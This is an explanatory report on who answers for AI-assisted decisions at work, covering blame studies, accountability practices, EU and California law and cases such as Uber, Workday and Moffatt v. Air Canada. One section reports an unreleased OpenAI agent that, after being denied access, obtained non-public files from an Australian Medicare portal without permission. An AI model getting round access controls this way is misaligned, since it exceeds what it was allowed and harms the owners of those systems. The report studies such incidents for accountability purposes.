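The clerk's name is on the decision to refuse the refund. If the customer goes to a newspaper, the company can truthfully say that a trained employee reviewed the decision, and readers may conclude that the clerk was careless.

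In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the people closest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures even though they had little control over it, which protects the system at their expense. She calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

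Reviewers who approve what they cannot assess are especially exposed to blame, because they have formal authority over the decision but little real authority. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek of the invoicing-software company Basware expects employees with a long queue of unexplained recommendations to click through them, and then to take the blame for decisions they could not realistically challenge. In Anthropic's study of planted commands, testers missed more than 86% of the commands. An employer that punished one of these testers for a miss would be treating the normal result of its own review process as a personal failing.

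Blaming a reviewer is fair, and does not make them a crumple zone, if they had the time, information and authority to stop an error but did not look. To judge whether the blame is fair, the company can check how often other reviewers catch the same kind of error under the same conditions. Daria Hvizdalova, head of AI adoption at the software company Make, suggests that reviewers who approve 99% of proposals are probably rubber-stamping them. Such a high approval rate is a reasonable warning sign, but planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch is a better test.

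Experiments suggest that people tend to be lenient towards a machine when a person is also at fault. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked participants about imaginary crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a person and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

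Companies may also benefit when no person makes the decision. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), Bigman and colleagues described cases of sex discrimination in hiring to participants. Participants were less outraged, and less likely to hold the organisation responsible, when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. They seem to have assumed that an algorithm has no prejudiced motive.

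Together, these results suggest that an employer might escape some blame by using an AI system, and that a human reviewer might then receive much of the remaining blame. But both studies used hypothetical cases, and people may judge differently when they have lost €600 themselves. Neither study tested an office in which a clerk approves an AI system's recommendations.

### How organisations assign responsibility

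Many organisations have not told their staff who is responsible for AI. In 2025, Asana, which sells software for managing work, surveyed 2,025 knowledge workers in the United States and United Kingdom. A third did not know whom to contact about an AI-related problem, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*. The same article cites the Wharton business school's 2025 report on AI adoption, which found that a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI.

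The similar figures measure different things. Some of Asana's respondents may never have been told that their company has named a contact. A company with a chief AI officer may still have nobody responsible for its refund agent. Managers in the OECD survey also worried about unclear accountability, so the uncertainty is not limited to junior staff.

Most individual users say they accept responsibility. In Microsoft's 2026 Work Trend Index, 86% of AI users said they treated AI output as a starting point and remained responsible for their own thinking. These self-reports do not show how carefully users check the output or what their employers would expect them to answer for.

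The usual advice is to name a responsible person. In *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, the Australian Signals Directorate tells large organisations to appoint a named executive accountable for the risks from their own use of AI and from attackers who use it. Hvizdalova wants every important AI workflow to have a named owner with the authority to change or suspend it. An executive who covers the whole company probably won't notice that an AI agent handling refunds has started to misread dates, so a large company would need owners for individual workflows too.

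Suppliers tend to stress the customer's responsibility. Jerry Caviston, chief executive of the software company Archive360, told ITPro that a company that lets an agent into its systems cannot simply blame the supplier for what follows, although the supplier may share responsibility for a defect. His argument is partly sound, because the deployer decides what the agent can reach, but software vendors also have an interest in making it. A customer should require the supplier by contract to report known faults and announce model changes.

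A named owner also needs records of the work. Alexander Feick of the security company eSentire told ITPro that a company should be able to reconstruct who or what started a piece of work, which evidence and tools the agent used, what it changed and which checks the work passed. Without these records, the manager could tell the customer that the refusal was a mistake, but not how it happened or whether other customers had the same problem.

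### An OpenAI agent and the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. After it was denied access to some information on the portal, it obtained non-public files without permission. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The company said the information it obtained included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. In an email to the agency that runs the portal, OpenAI added that the model had read parts of internal program files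 and settings.

News of the breach took three months to reach the prime minister's office. Documents that the government released on 23 November show where the delays occurred. The dates below are in Australian time, so the breach falls on 19 June, although most reports give 18 June.

| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
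| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI and, from 11 September, the agency that runs the portal |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 days | The prime minister's office as well, but not the public |

OpenAI discovered the breach during a review of past training and evaluation runs, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI told the agency, Services Australia, on 10 September by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Information Age reports that agency staff first read the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. The minister's advisers were told on 17 September. The next day, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

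Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered for the company at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Kwon apologised and called the company's response "not good enough". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it told anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his testimony that staff had also seen the breach as a technical matter and so contacted technical staff at the agency.

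In Baum and colleagues' terms, this was an apology with a partial excuse. The excuse is more plausible for the breach than for the delay. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agent to break in, and in June the company could not yet have learned from the later, larger attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI had chosen to run a model with fewer safeguards and let it reach the internet, and it could have taken precautions then. The delay left no responsibility gap, because by August OpenAI knew about both incidents and people decided how long to wait before telling the agency.

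The government also had to explain why its systems had not detected the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators would examine this, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

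This is a serious practical problem for any account of responsibility based on answering to the people affected, because they cannot demand an explanation for something they don't know about. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the parliament that they could choose whether to tell victims, and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so. OpenAI says it now notifies those affected immediately, even before it understands what happened. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours.

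Nobody appears to have faced consequences for the June breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article compiled partly by AI, reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

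On 10 November Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident, but it has not published the full review. Albanese said the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies. The published text recommends only that officials consider it, and sets no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

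The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The offence would apply to a company that developed a harmful AI model and did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would presumably not have to show that anyone at the company foresaw a particular breach. A company that had taken reasonable steps would not be punished, although in Baum and colleagues' view someone would still owe the victims an explanation.

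## What the law requires of organisations that use AI to decide

Australia's proposed offence would apply to companies that develop AI models, whereas most existing rules in Europe and the United States apply to organisations that use AI to make decisions. Some of these rules require a person to take part in a decision or oversee the system. Others determine who is liable for harm, whether or not a person took part in the decision.

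| Rule | When a person must be involved | Who answers for a breach | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Throughout the use of a high-risk system | Developer and deployer | Applies to employment systems from 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In most decisions with serious effects on someone, or afterwards if she contests one | The organisation that controls the data | In force since 2018 |
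| EU Platform Work Directive | Before a platform closes a worker's account, and when a worker asks for a review | The platform | Due in national law by 2 December 2026, but most states are late |
| California's SB 947 | Before an employer disciplines or fires someone mainly because of a system's output | The employer | Applies from 1 July 2027 |
| California's AB 316 | No requirement | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, if otherwise liable | In force since 1 January 2026 |

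### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, which are classified largely by their purpose. In employment, these include software for recruiting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating performance.

The appliance company's refund agent would fall outside that list, but it would probably be high-risk if the company used it to rank warehouse staff for redundancy. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose in this way can also take on the duties of a *provider*, the Act's term for the developer.

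The Act exempts some listed systems that only prepare a decision or look for patterns in past decisions. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, for instance by predicting how they will behave at work, so it would not apply to a model that scores each employee's chance of resigning. Whether such a model is on the list depends on how the company plans to use the scores.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

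- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using it at work. If a supplier builds a good override button but the employer gives one clerk 200 cases a day to review, the supplier may have met its duty while the employer has broken its own.

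Authorities can fine either of them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. The Act does not entitle a wrongly rejected applicant to damages, so she would have to sue under another law.

None of these duties applies to employment systems yet. The EU postponed them shortly before they were due to start in August 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Employment systems have the earlier date.

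### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Until then, the main EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

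Article 22 of the GDPR makes no exception for accurate systems. An employer whose system never made a mistake would still need a contract, a law or consent to let it dismiss people by itself. The stated aim of Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Better systems would therefore weaken the case for Article 14, but most of the case for Article 22 would remain.

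Because of the word "solely", an organisation might try to avoid the rule by having somebody click "approve" at the end. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidance adopted in 2018, under which human involvement counts only if it is meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks used to decide on loans. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. An employer that buys risk scores and nearly always follows them could be in a similar position, although the ruling was about credit.

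### How a court tested Uber's human reviewers

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber drivers in the United Kingdom and Portugal. Uber had closed their accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber argued that staff in Kraków had reviewed the flags, so the decisions were not solely automated. A lower court had accepted that argument in 2021.

The appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that the reviewers' role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had, and the drivers had not been able to talk to them before losing their accounts. In a related ruling on the same day, the court treated Uber's automatic allocation of rides as a decision that significantly affected drivers.

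The court therefore looked for evidence of what the reviewers knew and did, and expected Uber to supply it. An employer in Uber's position would need records of what its reviewers examined, how long they took and how often they overturned the system's decisions. The ruling set no minimum for any of these, and the court did not test whether the reviewers could tell fraud from honest driving. Courts in other EU countries do not have to follow the ruling, though they apply the same article.

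The court ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions to the drivers. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had still not explained the decisions adequately to two of them and owed €584,000 in penalties.

### Rules for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive goes further than the GDPR for people who find work through apps. It applies to businesses that organise individuals' paid work at a customer's request, at least partly online, and that use automated systems to monitor those workers or make decisions about them. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* points out that this includes businesses few people would call platforms. If the appliance company ran an app that assigned repair jobs to freelance electricians, the directive might cover it.

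Under Article 10 of the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or any other decision that is equally harmful. The platform needs enough staff to oversee its systems, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the systems. The platform may not dismiss or discipline staff for doing so, a protection that few other rules give overseers. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation.

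Article 11 lets workers ask for an explanation of any decision that a system made or supported. The platform must give written reasons for the most serious decisions, such as closing an account or refusing payment. A worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or compensate her.

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and by late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed theirs, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had acknowledged that France would miss the deadline. On 27 October, The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) reported that no country had fully complied, so either the three did so in the following weeks or the two sources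 judged compliance differently.

The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports that the European Commission responded to the deadline by urging governments to act swiftly. Workers in countries that missed the deadline generally cannot sue a private company under a directive alone, so most of the EU's estimated 43 million platform workers cannot yet use these rights, though they still have Article 22. The Commission can take late governments to court. Human Rights Watch notes that the EU's court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers.

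### California's law on firing and discipline

American federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some states have begun to legislate. On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which applies from 1 July 2027.

An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire an employee. Such systems include statistical models as well as AI, if they produce an output such as a score or recommendation that assists or replaces human discretion. An employer that relies "primarily" on the output must have a person corroborate the decision. If the person cannot corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

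The employee must receive a separate notice in plain language stating that the employer relied primarily on a system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom she can contact. She can also ask for a description of her data that the system used. Employers may not use these systems to infer an employee's protected status, such as her race or religion, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and act against them for it.

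National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example of how corroboration should work. Software reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer opens the employee's file and finds that the absences were protected leave, so the employer cannot use the flag to fire him.

But the law also lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data that produced the output. A reviewer who only reread the timecards would conclude that the employee had been absent. This is the law's most serious weakness, because it seems to allow a review without independent evidence.

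Another weakness is that the law does not define "primarily relies", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* observes. A manager who fires somebody over a low productivity score might claim that a five-minute conversation mattered more. But once somebody shows that an employer used a system to make the decision, the burden of proof shifts to the employer, who must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

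California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $100, an employer that considered only this penalty would save money by skipping reviews unless it expected to be caught more than one time in five. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, so the employer's liability could be much greater. The law gives employees no separate right to sue, though National Law Review expects some to try under an older California statute that lets workers enforce the labour code.

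SB 947 does not cover hiring, promotion or independent contractors. A union can waive it in a collective agreement that offers its own protection from algorithmic management. From 1 January 2027, a companion law, AB 1883, bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer people's emotions, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

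### When applicants sue the supplier

Discrimination law already covers hiring, but it was unclear whether an applicant could use it to sue the company that made the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening tools from Workday, a supplier of HR software, and was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. In 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California.

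The federal laws Mobley relied on apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In July, Judge Rita Lin let the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), continue on the theory that Workday was such an agent, because its customers had allegedly handed it the traditional job of screening applicants. She rejected the alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency, and the claim that it intended to discriminate.

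At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The order therefore means that a supplier can be liable as an agent, not that Workday is. Lin also wrote that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring to somebody else.

The main remaining theory is *disparate impact*, under which a practice can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did. In 2026 it held that federal age-discrimination law protects job applicants, HR Dive reported. It also allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood). *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal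 In AI Bias Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that in July Workday failed to get permission to appeal immediately on the age claims.

The latest dispute is over whether the applicants can sue as a group. In two filings on 10 November, Workday asked the court to reject nationwide classes that could include millions of people, and to break up the group suing over age discrimination (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

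Workday argues in part that human recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine the vacancies one by one. Lin was not persuaded by a similar argument in 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she held that common evidence could show whether the system disadvantages people over 40, however much weight each employer gives its recommendations.

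If Workday wins this time, it will be harder to hold a supplier liable when a human makes the final decision, even if that human usually follows the software. The participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment would also have counted as the decision-makers, although they largely copied a biased system's recommendations.

Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It says the applicants who gave statements described the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not switched on a disputed feature as from the 112 that had. This is a reasonable point about causation, but the court has not ruled on Workday's arguments. Workday denies discriminating and told reporters that its technology looks only at job qualifications, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026).

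### Blaming the AI

In California, somebody who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not defend a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This law, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026.

Under AB 316, defendants can still dispute that the system caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or show that somebody else was at fault. Suppose the appliance company had tested its refund agent carefully and the clerk had no way to spot the error. In a California negligence case, the company could not plead that the agent acted alone, but it might still win by proving that it took reasonable care. The customer would then bear the loss, so the law removes one defence but leaves the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

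The best-known case about this excuse is Canadian. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. It also linked to a page with Air Canada's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the trip, and the airline refused to pay.

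In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

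The decision applies ordinary law on careless misstatements to a chatbot, and suggests that a tribunal is unlikely to treat a company's software as a separate party. But it comes from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts, and Air Canada offered little evidence in its defence. The chatbot only gave information, so the case does not settle what happens when an AI agent signs a contract or pays out money against its instructions. The tribunal also did not consider whether the chatbot's supplier should share the cost.

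### Objections to human-review duties

Critics such as Green object that a duty to review produces rubber-stamping, and the experiments on hiring and on dangerous commands support them. Lawmakers have partly responded. Article 26 requires reviewers to have competence and authority, and the Platform Work Directive protects them from punishment. But none of these rules requires an organisation to show how many errors its reviewers catch. A regulator could reasonably ask for this under Article 14, which calls for oversight to be effective, and planting errors for reviewers to find would be a practical way to measure it.

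A review duty can still be useful when reviewers catch few errors. Under SB 947, a fired employee at least learns that a system was involved and whom to ask about it. These rights also help her find evidence for a discrimination claim.

Another objection is that lawmakers wrote the rules for single decisions, whereas agents take long series of actions. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes systems with clear boundaries, stable risks and neatly divided roles. They find its oversight duties ill-suited to agents meant to work largely without people. They also think agents widen the gap between what developers and deployers know about a system.

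Baum and colleagues reply that limits set in advance are arguably a form of oversight that Article 14 allows. The wording supports this reading, because the article ties oversight to a system's risks, autonomy and context, and does not require anyone to approve each action. An employer that wrote clear limits, set conditions for escalation and kept a working stop button would have a fair case that it complied, though no court has tested this argument.

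The objection is stronger against rules about dismissal. Suppose a scheduling agent gives a packer slightly worse shifts every week until she resigns. Nobody decided to fire her, so SB 947 might not apply. The Platform Work Directive covers decisions that are as harmful as closing an account, but any single rota may not be harmful enough to count. Discrimination law could handle this better because it can consider the overall effect, though only after the harm is done.

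Businesses and some politicians worry that strict duties will deter useful systems. Newsom vetoed an earlier version of the No Robo Bosses Act in October 2025 for this reason. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports his complaint that the bill imposed notice requirements on firms using "even the most innocuous tools". He also thought its limits on customer ratings could stop employers from rewarding good staff.

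The 2026 law, SB 947, addresses much of this objection. The earlier bill would have applied to nearly all employment decisions, covered contractors and usually required notice before use. SB 947 concentrates on firing and discipline, where a mistake harms the employee most, and requires notice only afterwards. But it leaves out hiring, and recruiting was the most common use of AI in SHRM's survey of HR departments. Neither the objection nor the reply rests on much data, because there is little evidence on how many useful tools such duties deter.

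### Enforcement so far

The AI Act's employment duties and SB 947 do not yet apply, so the best evidence on compliance comes from an older, narrower law in New York City. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit and notify candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18 and notices from 13.

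They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human discretion, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer can therefore avoid the law by saying that its recruiters make the real decisions. A duty that depends on how much people rely on a system, as SB 947's does, could have the same problem, although the burden of proof should help.

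New York's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the state's comptroller published an audit of the city department in charge, which had received two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one likely violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

The small number of complaints is unsurprising, since people rarely complain about a tool they don't know about. Lawsuits may not reveal the tool either, because an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without a court deciding whether it used AI, as two recent decisions show (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026, *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI*). SB 947 will require employers to tell the people they fire about their use of AI, but not the applicants they reject. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require deployers to inform applicants as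 well.
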